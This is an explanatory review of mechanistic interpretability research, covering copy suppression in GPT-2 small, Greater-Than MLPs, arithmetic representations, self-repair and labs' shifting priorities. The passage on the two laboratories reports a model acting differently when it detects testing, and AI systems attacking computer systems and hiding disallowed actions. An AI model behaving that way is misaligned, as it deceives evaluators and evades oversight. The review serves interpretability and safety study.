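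One reply agreed with much of this but pointed out that researchers had used causal scrubbing on many small models with decent success. Its author had checked published explanations of how small networks do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, and found that they held up quite well. Shlegeris accepted that the method had found some uses. His pessimism concerned larger models, so these cases don't contradict him.

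Thomas Kwa, another commenter, asked whether the pessimism extended to circuits without labels, such as those ACDC finds, if they helped with a practical task. The person who replied said that Shlegeris had meant explanations that people can fully understand. They had no strong view about unlabelled circuits and thought the answer would depend on the model's architecture and on how small the circuit had to be. Finding the components that matter could therefore still be useful even if researchers cannot fully explain what they do.

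Others disagreed about how high the standard should be. An early commenter on causal scrubbing was enthusiastic but worried that its standard for accepting a circuit as genuine was too high. The question also came up in the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a dialogue that included Shlegeris. John Wentworth considered 99% a reasonable everyday standard and thought that some cases might need far more. But he argued that researchers could make useful progress without a complete explanation by finding a small set of variables that almost fully determines some other part of the model. They could then rule out everything else as a direct influence on that part.

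Rohin Shah replied that people who look for circuits are already trying to do this, but that they don't reach 99% even for a single behaviour while keeping the explanation small. The induction results fit his description. The simple account was small and recovered 35%. The researchers reached 89% only by adding more heads, more tokens and a list of exceptions, even though they were studying just two heads in a two-layer model.

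## How much of one head's behaviour can a single hypothesis explain?

Wang and colleagues described what heads do on sentences about two people, and Redwood Research studied induction heads at positions where copying tends to help. The same heads also run on all the other text a model reads, where they might do something different or more general. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that a single hypothesis could explain 76.9% of one head's effect on ordinary web text. The head was 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads.

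### A head that works against the right answer

On the John and Mary prompts, heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit of the correct name, which is odd for a trained model. Olsson and colleagues had noticed similar behaviour in repeated text. After "Barack Obama … Barack", some heads attend to "Obama" and make it less likely to come next, the opposite of what an induction head does.

McDougall and colleagues use the term negative heads for heads that mainly reduce the model's confidence in particular tokens. They proposed that the negative heads in GPT-2 small all do one thing, which they called copy suppression: if earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, the head attends back to it and lowers its logit.

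The standard example is "All's fair in love and war". Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict "love", which has just appeared in the text. Head 10.7 attends to "love" and lowers its logit, so "war" becomes the top prediction. Without the head, the model completes the phrase as "love and love". In another example, from a text about people who picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords, the head stops the model from predicting a third "Adobe" right after the second.

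The hypothesis also explains the John and Mary result. The Name Mover Heads predict "John", which is already in the sentence, so the negative heads suppress it. Copying is correct here, so suppressing "John" hurts the prediction, but not enough to change the model's answer. To test whether the negative heads were responding to the Name Movers' prediction, the researchers replaced the input those heads receive from the Name Movers with activations from prompts about unrelated names. The negative heads then attended about equally to "John" and the first "Mary", so their preference for "John" had come from the Name Movers' prediction. The average difference in attention was 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

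Head 10.7 also ranked first among GPT-2 small's heads for suppressing the next token in a repeated sequence of random tokens. These sequences contain no sentences about two people, so the name "Negative Name Mover" describes one case of a more general behaviour.

### Where the head matters most

For text, the researchers used OpenWebText, an open copy of the kind of web pages GPT-2 learned from. They replaced the head's output with its average and recorded how much the loss rose at each position. They then sampled from the 5% of positions where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total benefit to the model. A position counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

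- the logit lens, applied just before the head, showed a token from the text among the model's ten most likely predictions;
- that token was one of the two the head attended to most;
- that token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

Of the sampled positions, 80% met all three conditions. This is good evidence about the cases where the head is most useful, but it is little evidence about the other 95% of positions. It is also correlational, so the head could be attending to a predicted token for some reason other than the prediction.

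The researchers also separately ablated the head's direct path to the output and its paths through later components. Most of the head's effect on the loss came through the direct path, so they could concentrate on what it writes to the final logits without explaining what later layers do with its output.

### What the weights show

To find out what the head writes, McDougall and colleagues used its weights, much as Elhelo and Geva did, to calculate how attending to each token alone would change the logits. They represented each token by the output of the first MLP layer instead of by its embedding. In GPT-2 small, that output seems to replace the embedding, since deleting the original embedding just after the layer slightly lowers the average loss, from 3.047 to 3.044.

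For 84.7% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most. By chance, this would happen for about one token in 5,000. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "that". This makes some sense, because seeing "the" once gives little reason to expect it again, so earlier layers would do little copying for the head to suppress.

The calculated result also held on real text. In 78.2% of cases where the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most. In 42% of the pairs of positions the researchers examined, the attended token was in the top ten but not the most suppressed. In nine-tenths of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close variant, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons", or "wrapping" when it attended to "Wrap". Such variants have similar vectors, but the researchers judged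 that this similarity did not fully explain the effect. They suggested a slightly broader hypothesis, that the head suppresses a word and its relatives.

For the QK weights, the researchers built a grid with a row for each token the model might be predicting and a column for each token the head might attend to. If the hypothesis is right, each row's highest attention score should be in the column for the same token. For example, the highest score in the row for "love" should be in the column for "love". This was true for 95.7% of tokens.

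A head that simply matched similar vectors might produce the same diagonal. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to turn the final residual stream into logits, so the vector for "the model is predicting love" resembles the vector for "this token is love". To test this, the researchers repeated the calculation with rows for the token at the current position, using the first MLP's output again. The diagonal entries ranked much lower. A Duplicate Token Head, which matches the current token with earlier copies, showed the reverse pattern. So head 10.7 attends to tokens the model predicts, at least when nothing else is in its input.

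On real inputs, the head gave each of its two main tokens an average of 21% of its attention at the positions where it helped most. When the researchers reduced the keys at those tokens to the idealised token vector, attention to them fell by a median of 9 percentage points, so the keys evidently contain more than the token's identity.

### Deleting everything except the hypothesised function

Instead of removing the whole head, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that removes everything the head does apart from what they claimed it does. If the claim is complete, the model should behave as if nobody had touched the head. They called this copy suppression-preserving ablation, or CSPA, and it works as follows:

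1. At a given position, use the logit lens to find how probable the model considers each token that has already appeared.
2. Keep what the head moves from the 5% of earlier tokens with the highest probabilities. Replace what it moves from all the others with an average.
3. For each token that remains, keep only the part of the head's output that lies along that token's own direction in the unembedding matrix, and only if that part lowers the token's logit.
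4. Compare the model's predictions with its normal ones.

In "All's fair in love and", the ablation keeps only the part of the head's output that lowers the logit of "love". If the head also directly raised the logit of "war", for example, step 3 would remove that effect.

The score compares two average KL divergences from the normal model:

effect explained = 1 − (average KL under CSPA / average KL under mean ablation)

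Mean ablation here replaces the head's entire direct effect with an average. As an invented example, if mean ablation gives an average KL divergence of 0.100 and CSPA gives 0.0231, the score is 1 − 0.0231/0.100 = 0.769, or 76.9%. A score of 100% would mean that CSPA left the predictions unchanged, and 0% that it changed them as much as mean ablation did. The score divides averages taken over all the sampled text, so it depends mostly on positions where the head has a large effect.

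The researchers also applied the two halves of the ablation separately and tried other measures:

| Test of head 10.7 | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Restricting which tokens it can move information from (step 2) | 95.2% |
| Restricting what it can write (step 3) | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions | 76.9% |
| Both, in the 1% of positions where removing the head changes the predictions most | 88.1% |
| Both, measured by the average change in loss | 82% |
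| Both, measured by the average size of the change in loss | 45% |

Restricting what the head writes causes a drop of 18.9 percentage points, much more than restricting which tokens it writes about. The related words may account for part of this drop. When the head attends to "prisons" and suppresses "prison", step 3 keeps only the part of that suppression that lies along the direction for "prisons".

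The 82% and the 45% use the same ablation and the same text, but the 82% lets errors cancel. If CSPA makes the loss too high at one position and too low at another, the two offset each other, whereas the 45% counts both as errors. There is plenty of room for cancellation because head 10.7 raises the loss on almost as many tokens as it lowers it on, though it lowers the loss on average. The researchers also attributed the low score to changes in the probabilities of tokens that the model already rates as unlikely, which barely affect KL divergence. If the head moves the right answer from a probability of one in a million to one in ten million, the loss rises noticeably while the KL divergence hardly moves. CSPA discards many such effects because it keeps only tokens with relatively high probabilities.

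When the researchers applied CSPA to every head in the last three layers, head 10.7's 76.9% was the highest score, as expected if the test detects copy suppression. But the restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, most of which are not negative heads. A score somewhat above 50% is therefore weak evidence that a head does copy suppression, and it is more informative to compare the 76.9% with other heads' scores than with zero.

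### When and how strongly the head acts

The 95.2% in the table shows that nearly all of the head's effect comes from tokens the model strongly predicts. Step 2 keeps the head's real attention weights and discards only what the head moves from other tokens. The result therefore doesn't show that the prediction causes the head to attend to predicted tokens, or explain why it attends strongly in one sentence and weakly in another.

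McDougall and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They left the OV side intact but recalculated the head's attention to each token using only the component of the residual stream along that token's unembedding direction, which encodes how strongly the model predicts that token. This preserved only 25% of the head's effect.

They then added the directions of related words to the test and fitted a scaling factor and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, so that some tokens could attract more attention than others for the same level of prediction. These changes raised the score to 61%. With roughly 100,000 fitted numbers, the new hypothesis is much looser than the original, and it still leaves out over a third of the effect.

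The researchers acknowledged that this result suggests the head has other important functions, but they had reasons to think that most of the missing effect is still copy suppression. They looked at the 57 positions out of 6,000 where the improved test departed most from the normal model. In 39 of them, the head attended most to a capitalised word, a much higher share than such words make up in ordinary text. This suggested that the test was missing some cases where the model should suppress a name, rather than that the head was doing an unrelated job. They also found that the part of the query perpendicular to the predicted token's direction tends to matter in the same places as the part along it. On the John and Mary prompts, both parts come from the Name Mover Heads, and the perpendicular part has slightly more influence on where head 10.7 attends.

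The team could not say what the unexplained part represents. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing called this the main limitation of the project in an accompanying post, *All's Fair in Love and Love*. The claim that survives all the tests is that head 10.7 mostly lowers the logits of tokens that the model predicts and has already seen. The paper states that it does not explain precisely when or how much this happens.

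It is also uncertain why the model has such a head. The researchers suggested three reasons, all speculative. The head may keep the model from being overconfident, since removing its direct effect turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. It may correct crude copying by earlier layers. Or it may compensate for the shared embedding matrix, which would otherwise make the model tend to repeat the current token, although copy suppression also occurs, more weakly, in Pythia models, which do not share the matrix. Disabling the copying heads leaves this head fewer copied predictions to remove, which explains 39% of the self-repair the researchers measured on the John and Mary task.

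### What one head cost

The work took place in a 2023 training programme for new safety researchers. Three people ran the experiments, and two researchers with more experience supervised them. They made the most progress in a two-week sprint at the start, but refining the ablation, checking it and writing it up took much longer.

According to the post, the team was convinced for a long time that the head's query simply read off the predicted token, because they had only run experiments that made this look true. The projection test that scored 25% changed their minds, and they advise other researchers to look for experiments that could disprove an idea as early as possible. Rushing spent almost two weeks on a theory of self-repair that the results repeatedly failed to support.

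McDougall and colleagues developed the ablation in rounds. They ran a version on web text and used an interactive display to find places where the head was clearly suppressing a copied word but the ablation missed it. They worked out why and adjusted the ablation. This is how they noticed that the head also suppresses related words. Working in rounds is a sensible way to improve a hypothesis, but it means they shaped the test around behaviour they already regarded as copy suppression. A score on a second head, with the ablation fixed in advance, would be stronger evidence for the method.

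Multiplying this effort by the 144 heads in GPT-2 small would give a poor estimate of the work needed to explain them all. Some heads would go faster with the tools already built, but head 10.7 was probably one of the easier ones, because most of its effect is direct and its output can be read in terms of single tokens. The team found likely copy suppressors in GPT-2 Medium, where the two heads that stood out most in the QK test were among the three most negative on the John and Mary task. In larger models, they found no head whose output matched the unembedding directions as cleanly.

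### Two laboratories change their priorities

Neel Nanda, the study's main supervisor, leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. By July 2025 he no longer expected the field to reverse-engineer models completely. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, he thought detecting 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, could still help a great deal if researchers combined it with other safety methods.

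In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering in favour of problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. Nanda, Conmy and McDougall, three of the five people who wrote the copy suppression study, co-wrote the announcement.

They gave several reasons. They were disappointed with progress on the ambitious goal, including their own. Most existing techniques work poorly on the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models acting over many steps and reasoning at length. Self-repair makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. They also excluded very small language models, such as GPT-2 small, from the settings they consider reliably worth exploring, because it is too easy to spend months on quirks that don't generalise. They think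 projects on such models can still be great but need a stronger justification.

Their main example of the alternative concerns Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because it detected that it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic built a vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, which raised the rate to about 8%. The researchers did not need to know what any attention head computes. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent years, did no better than the simple vector.

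Nanda and colleagues want researchers to measure progress by what an explanation lets them do, and they would apply the same standard to ambitious reverse-engineering. They would not accept a figure such as 76.9% as enough by itself, because it is hard to say what an explanation with 23% missing is good for. But they accept a correct prediction about the model's behaviour as a test of understanding, provided it is not phrased purely in interpretability terms. The copy suppression hypothesis predicts behaviour in this way, for example that removing one head will make GPT-2 small continue "All's fair in love and" with "love".

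Anthropic's team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

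Lindsey's reasons have more to do with new needs than with past disappointments. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from reading their outputs. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what the models were representing internally when they did so. These questions are about particular actions by very large models, and answering them with a head-by-head account like the one for GPT-2 small would take far too long.

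### The case for continuing

Neither announcement calls for detailed work to stop. Nanda and colleagues' claim is about where one more researcher would help most. They describe reverse-engineering as one bet among several, say they can't rule out that it would succeed with more time, and report that their team disagrees about how much undirected science to do.

Some readers thought even this went too far. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for. Others replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability welcomed the change and said the outcome had been foreseeable for years. The appeal to Newton is a weak argument for any particular project, since researchers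 on unsuccessful projects could make it too.

The post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that if researchers judge interpretability by its performance on tasks, it has to compete with methods that ignore a model's internals and need fewer resources. The work that survives will then be whatever wins those comparisons, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model better. This risk is real, but the objection would be more persuasive if detailed explanations had some other reliable measure of success. The spread from 45% to 82% for the same ablation of the same head shows how far they are from having one.

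Later uses of its findings provide better support for detailed work. In *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, Campregher and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that contradict something the model has learned. For example, a passage places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model must say where the tower is. Certain heads push the model towards the true answer. This could suggest that they detect false statements, and that strengthening them might make the model more truthful.

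Campregher and colleagues found that these heads suppress copied text in general, and that strengthening them can also inhibit correct facts. An importance score could not have revealed this, because the heads matter for factual answers when the prompt's text is wrong. A researcher who knows the heads' function has a reason to try prompts where the text is right. In larger models, the heads' behaviour was more specialised and varied more with the subject of the prompt, so a description that fits a small model needs retesting in a large one.

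## How are hypotheses about MLPs tested, when each one does many things?

McDougall and colleagues could describe most of what head 10.7 does by naming the token it attends to and the token whose logit it lowers. MLP layers are harder to describe because researchers have no attention pattern to base a first guess on, and because the layers respond to whatever mixture of information has built up in the residual stream. Researchers therefore rely on patching, the logit lens and a stricter test that replaces the MLP's output with a formula.

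### Thousands of neurons in one layer

An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, which are the entries of the long vector between its two matrices:

MLP(x) = a₁(x)v₁ + a₂(x)v₂ + a₃(x)v₃ + …

Here x is the vector the MLP reads, a₁(x) is the first neuron's activation, and v₁ is the vector this neuron writes. The input changes how strongly a neuron writes its vector but not which vector it writes.

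Each MLP has 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 small and 16,384 in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. Different tasks use different neurons, even within arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons that matter most when a model adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were important only for that operation.

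An MLP's weights are also less informative than a head's, because an MLP is non-linear. Its response to two pieces of information together can differ from the sum of its responses to each, whereas a head's OV matrix is linear, so its outputs for separate tokens add up.

### The Greater-Than MLPs

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) found the Greater-Than circuit, part of which ACDC later recovered. Across 10,000 sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1517 to the year 15", GPT-2 small gave valid endings a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid ones.

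The corrupted prompts have a start year ending in 01. On these prompts, a component that normally raises the logits of numbers above 17 will raise the logits of all numbers above 01, including the wrong answers from 02 to 17. Patching with these prompts therefore causes errors without changing anything else about the sentence.

The researchers first patched the direct path from each head and MLP to the logits. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and one head had the largest effects. An MLP at the end of the sentence has no direct access to the earlier "17", so the researchers patched the paths into these four MLPs to find what supplies it. They found seven heads, which attend to the start year. The logit lens showed that the heads' output favours the start year's two digits over every other token.

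The logit lens gave different results for the MLPs. The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 favour the numbers above the start year. MLP 11 does something similar but mainly favours roughly the first 50 years after the start year, which fits the length of a typical war. MLP 8 shows no such pattern. Hanna and colleagues suspected that it works mainly through the later MLPs, and patching supported this. Performance fell by 14% when they patched MLP 8's direct path to the output and by 39% when they patched its paths through the other MLPs. For MLP 10, the direct path mattered more. Patching it lowered performance by 56%, compared with 16% for the paths through the other MLPs.

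The logit lens leaves out the rescaling that the model applies before it calculates the logits. To check whether this had distorted their results, the researchers patched direct paths with the 01 prompts and recorded how each number's logit changed. The patterns matched those from the logit lens except in size.

They then patched each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons separately. Most had almost no effect, and none of the important ones computed greater-than. A single neuron can't, because it can only write one fixed pattern more or less strongly, and greater-than needs different patterns for different start years. If the start year ends in 35, the MLP should raise the logit for 50 relative to the logit for 20, but if it ends in 65, the MLP should lower both. The MLP therefore needs several neurons with different patterns. The combined output of the ten most important neurons was a rough version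 of greater-than, and the top 100 or 200 gave a sharper one.

The table shows which claims have causal support.

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The seven heads and four MLPs are enough for most of the behaviour | Give the real start year only to the circuit's paths, and 01 to everything else | 89.5% of the probability difference remains |
| The model needs them | Give 01 to the circuit and the real year to everything else | The probability difference falls to −36.6%, so wrong answers become more likely than right ones |
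| MLPs 9 and 10 directly raise numbers above the start year | Logit lens, repeated by patching direct paths | Supported |
| Many neurons in MLP 10 share the work | Patch neurons' direct paths, separately and in a group of ten | Supported |
| The MLPs rely on an ordered layout of the years in their input | Delete the dimensions that contain this layout | Little change, so not supported |

For their last claim, Hanna and colleagues tried to explain how the MLPs compare years. When they plotted the MLPs' inputs in two dimensions, the start years lay in order along a curve, which suggested that the MLPs might use this arrangement. But deleting the arrangement made little difference. They also removed from the heads' outputs all the information about the year that a linear method could extract, and the probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%. They concluded that they could not say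 how the MLPs compare years. The MLPs might have memorised which numbers follow each start year.

The researchers also tried other sentences, such as "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17". GPT-2 small should complete this one with a number below 32, but it uses the same circuit and predicts a higher one. So "these MLPs compute greater-than" is accurate only if it means that they make numbers above the one they receive more likely, even when the sentence requires a lower one.

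### Replacing an MLP with a formula

These experiments support a description of the MLPs' outputs, but they don't test whether that description covers everything in the outputs that matters. Researchers can test this by substituting the hypothesis for the MLP:

1. Write the hypothesis as a formula f that predicts the MLP's output from the prompt.
2. Split the real output into two parts, MLP(x) = f(x) + r(x), where r(x) is whatever the formula misses.
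3. Run the model on a prompt and keep f(x), but replace r(x) with the remainder from a different, randomly chosen prompt.
4. Check whether the model still behaves as before.

Step 2 works for any formula because r(x) is the difference between the prediction and the real output. Step 3 applies causal scrubbing to one part of a component's output to test the claim that the remainder carries nothing the model needs.

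Deleting the remainder is easier than replacing it but tests something slightly different. In an invented example, two MLPs each write a single number, and the hypothesis for both is f(x) = 3x. MLP A writes 3x + 10, while MLP B writes 3x + 10 when x is even and 3x + 14 when x is odd. The table shows what each MLP passes on when x is 4, with the replacement remainder taken from x = 7.

| MLP | Real output | Remainder deleted | Remainder resampled |
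|---|---|---|---|
| A | 22 | 12 | 22 |
| B | 22 | 12 | 26 |

When a formula is subtracted from the outputs of MLPs A and B, the remainder is constant in A but depends on whether x is odd in B. Deleting the remainder damages both MLPs equally, so that test doesn't reveal this difference. Resampling does, by replacing the remainder with its value from another input. This leaves A's output unchanged but changes B's when x is odd in one input and even in the other.

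The formula also has to be much simpler than the MLP. A table listing the MLP's output for every prompt would leave no remainder, so it would pass the test without explaining anything. One safeguard is to fit the formula on some inputs and test it on others.

### Addition as turning a clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, used substitution to study how three language models add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. They did most of their detailed work on GPT-J, which gets 80.5% of these problems right.

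Their hypothesis is that the models represent a number by its size and its position on four circles. Each circle works like a clock face, with 2, 5, 10 or 100 hours. On the ten-hour face, 37 points to 7. Adding 45 turns the hand five hours past that, and it wraps round to 2. On the hundred-hour face, the hand moves from 37 to 82. Both positions fit the right answer, 82. In symbols, the vector for a number a is

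f(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The researchers fitted the matrix C to the model's activations. It turns the nine numbers in the brackets into a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the resulting shape a helix, because a point that circles while moving along a line traces a spiral.

They first tested this description on the residual stream at the first number's position. They ran the model on a problem with a different first number, patched in a vector for the original number, and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. At the best layer, the real vector raised it by 8.34 and the helix by 7.21. A standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by 3.09. The helix still beat the statistical summary on numbers left out of the fitting.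 When the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the helix had no causal effect, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit the numbers in any order.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 11 of GPT-J's 28 MLPs accounted for 95% of the effect of patching them all. They replaced each one's output with a fitted helix for the sum, a + b, and measured how much of the MLP's effect survived. The fit improved steadily from layer 14 to layer 18. From layer 19 it worsened, and the MLPs affected the logits more directly. They concluded that the earlier MLPs build a representation of the sum and the later ones convert it into an answer.

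They also tested what information the neurons take as input. They chose the 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total, and replaced all the others with their averages. The model still solved 80% of the problems. They then replaced the input to each chosen neuron with a formula built from a, b, a + b and their positions on the four circles. The model performed roughly 75% as well as it did with the neurons' real inputs.

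This is good evidence that most of what these neurons respond to is periodic in the two numbers and their sum. But each formula has 27 adjustable numbers, so it is a fairly loose description of a neuron. The researchers also dropped the remainder instead of resampling it, so the missing quarter could come from information the formula leaves out or just from the loss of something constant, as in MLP A. Dropping the remainder may also make the test too lenient, because it can't feed misleading values to later layers as resampling can.

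The experiments support a claim about what the MLPs take in and produce, but they don't show how the MLPs turn two helices into one. The researchers suspect that the MLPs use trigonometric identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but could not isolate this calculation in the model.

Kantamneni and Tegmark ruled out failure to carry a digit as the explanation for GPT-J's addition mistakes. When the model gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time, which resembles a carrying error. But failure to carry would make answers that are 10 too low especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and they were not. The researchers instead traced the errors to the last stage, where the model's logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right answer also score highly.

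### Many small rules

Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, though they focused on Llama3-8B, and they reached a different conclusion. They argue that the models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, which they call a bag of heuristics, rather than by using a single algorithm. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range, including 158, the answer to "226 − 68 =". Other neurons respond when the first number is even or when one of the numbers lies in a certain range. Each neuron raises the right answer's logit only a little, but together they make it the top prediction.

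For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the model were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance. The researchers looked at when these neurons were active, drew up a list of rules, and wrote a program to match neurons to rules. A neuron matched a rule if there was enough overlap between the prompts where it contributed most and the prompts the rule predicted. The program matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation. This figure is hard to interpret on its own because the researchers derived the rules from the same neurons.

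Two knockout experiments provide stronger evidence. In the first, the researchers zeroed all the neurons matched to one rule. Accuracy on problems covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. In the second, for each problem, they knocked out neurons matched to any of the rules that applied to it. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of the relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

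These results show that the rules predict where a neuron will matter. But a knockout removes everything the neuron does, so it can't show whether the rule is a complete description. Some neurons also didn't respond to problems their rule covers. A substitution test would set each neuron to the value its rule predicts and resample the rest.

The researchers also used a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers to test two explanations for the model's errors. The first was that too few rules cover the difficult problems. The wrong answers had more matching neurons on average, which counts against this. The second was that the matching neurons don't raise the right answer enough. The sample gave this some support, though the difference was slight.

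The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds to even numbers fits the heuristics account, and it also fits the helix account because evenness is a position on the two-hour clock. The accounts differ mainly over whether the model builds a single representation of the sum that later layers use. The helix substitutions are good evidence that GPT-J does. They worked less well in Llama3.1-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that model probably uses a modified algorithm, and suggest that its more complicated type of MLP may be the reason.

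### Are whole components the right unit?

In both accounts of addition, no single MLP performs the whole computation, and each MLP contains many neurons with different roles. Heads can share a function too. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, the study of sums that are one too high, the researchers also added each involved head's output to the model's activations on a simple prompt where the right answer was to repeat a digit. One head raised the model's score for the next digit up, another lowered the score for the digit below, a third raised the scores for all higher digits, and a fourth lowered the score for the digit itself. The combined output of nine heads added one, though no head in the circuit did so alone.

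One approach is to test hypotheses about units smaller than a whole MLP. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an AI system that tests rival descriptions of a single unit. They applied it mostly to sparse autoencoder features, but also to individual MLP neurons in models whose weights are mostly zero. For each description, the system writes 12 prompts that should activate the unit and 12 similar ones that should not. It scores the description on seven measures and revises it. If two clearly different descriptions score about equally well, the system reports both and flags the unit as having several meanings.

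One feature was first described as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology, but the control prompts showed that it responds to informal French. Another feature had no single best description, since code and equations explained its activity about as well as medical research terms did.

Revised descriptions ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on the language model that wrote them. This is weaker evidence of improvement than it sounds, because a random ranking of four revisions and one original would put a revision first 80% of the time. The ranking also doesn't use interventions, so it tests what activates a unit but not what the unit does to the output. The flagged cases still matter for claims about MLPs, because if one feature or neuron can have several unrelated meanings, a one-line description of a whole layer can only summarize what the layer does on a particular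 set of prompts.

A single neuron may also be the wrong unit to test, because a computation can be spread across several neurons or heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead split the 24 weight matrices of a small four-layer language model into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes along one direction in its output. A piece can span all the heads or neurons in a layer. Training the decomposition produced nearly 10,000 pieces that the model uses, about 205 of which are needed at any one token position.

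The method also trains a second network to predict which pieces are necessary on each input. Removing the others in any combination, wholly or partly, should then leave the output unchanged. This test is stricter than removing them all at once, because two pieces might cancel each other out, so that removing only one would change the output but removing both would not. The researchers tried random combinations and also used a search algorithm to find the most damaging ones.

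Random removals raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84, about the original model's loss after 27% of its training. The search did more damage the longer it ran, with the KL divergence from the original model reaching 0.83 after 20 steps and 25 after 160. So the pieces marked as unnecessary are only approximately unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search would not necessarily be desirable.

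One head in the model's second layer puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head. But several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens, and one pair of pieces spread across these heads seems to be responsible, which complicates the label. Removing the query half of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended there strongly, while removing other query pieces made no visible difference.

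The same head also seems to help the model attend to earlier punctuation and line breaks, through a different pair of pieces. The evidence for this second role comes from the weights and attention scores, not from an ablation. "Previous-token head" accurately describes what this head mostly does, but the behaviour is not confined to this head.

The smaller pieces may also have more than one role. In some versions of the decomposition, a piece appeared to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether its input pointed along the direction it reads or against it. Bushnaq and colleagues added a training penalty on frequently used pieces to encourage the method to split them, but say they are not confident this is the best way.

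## When does removing a component hide what it does?

Removing a component may barely affect a model's performance even when a researcher has correctly described what the component does. GPT-2 small's three Name Mover Heads copy the right name, so removing them should greatly reduce the model's preference for that name. But *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing all three lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. A researcher who saw only those two numbers might wrongly reject the hypothesis that these heads copy the name.

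The drop was small because later heads changed their output. The eight Backup Name Mover Heads raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

### Three units of contribution, one unit of damage

In an invented example, head A adds 3 to a model's logit difference, and a researcher removes it.

| Component | Contribution before | Contribution after | Change |
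|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Negative head | −1.0 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Backup head | 0.3 | 1.5 | +1.2 |
| Everything else | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Logit difference | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |

Head A's direct effect on the model's score is 3, but removing the head lowers the score by only 1. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the change in the model's score minus the change in the removed head's direct effect. Here, self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2.

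McDougall and colleagues divide the repair among the later components. If a component contributes x before the removal and y after it, then

share of repair = (y − x) / (sum of y − x over all later components)

In the example, the negative head accounts for 0.8/2, or 40%, and the backup head for 60%. By this formula, copy suppression in GPT-2 small's two negative heads together explains 39% of the repair after the Name Movers are removed. A component that changes in the unhelpful direction gets a negative share, so the other shares can add up to more than 100%.

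### Where the compensation comes from

Removing the Name Movers leaves the negative heads with less of a prediction to suppress, so they suppress less, which offsets part of the loss from the removal.

McDougall and colleagues found from the weights that backup heads attend less to a name when the Name Movers are copying it. Removing the Name Movers makes the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it themselves. It isn't clear which signal normally reduces their attention. Removing only the part of the Name Movers' output that raises the logit of "John", the obvious candidate, barely changed what most of the backup heads did.

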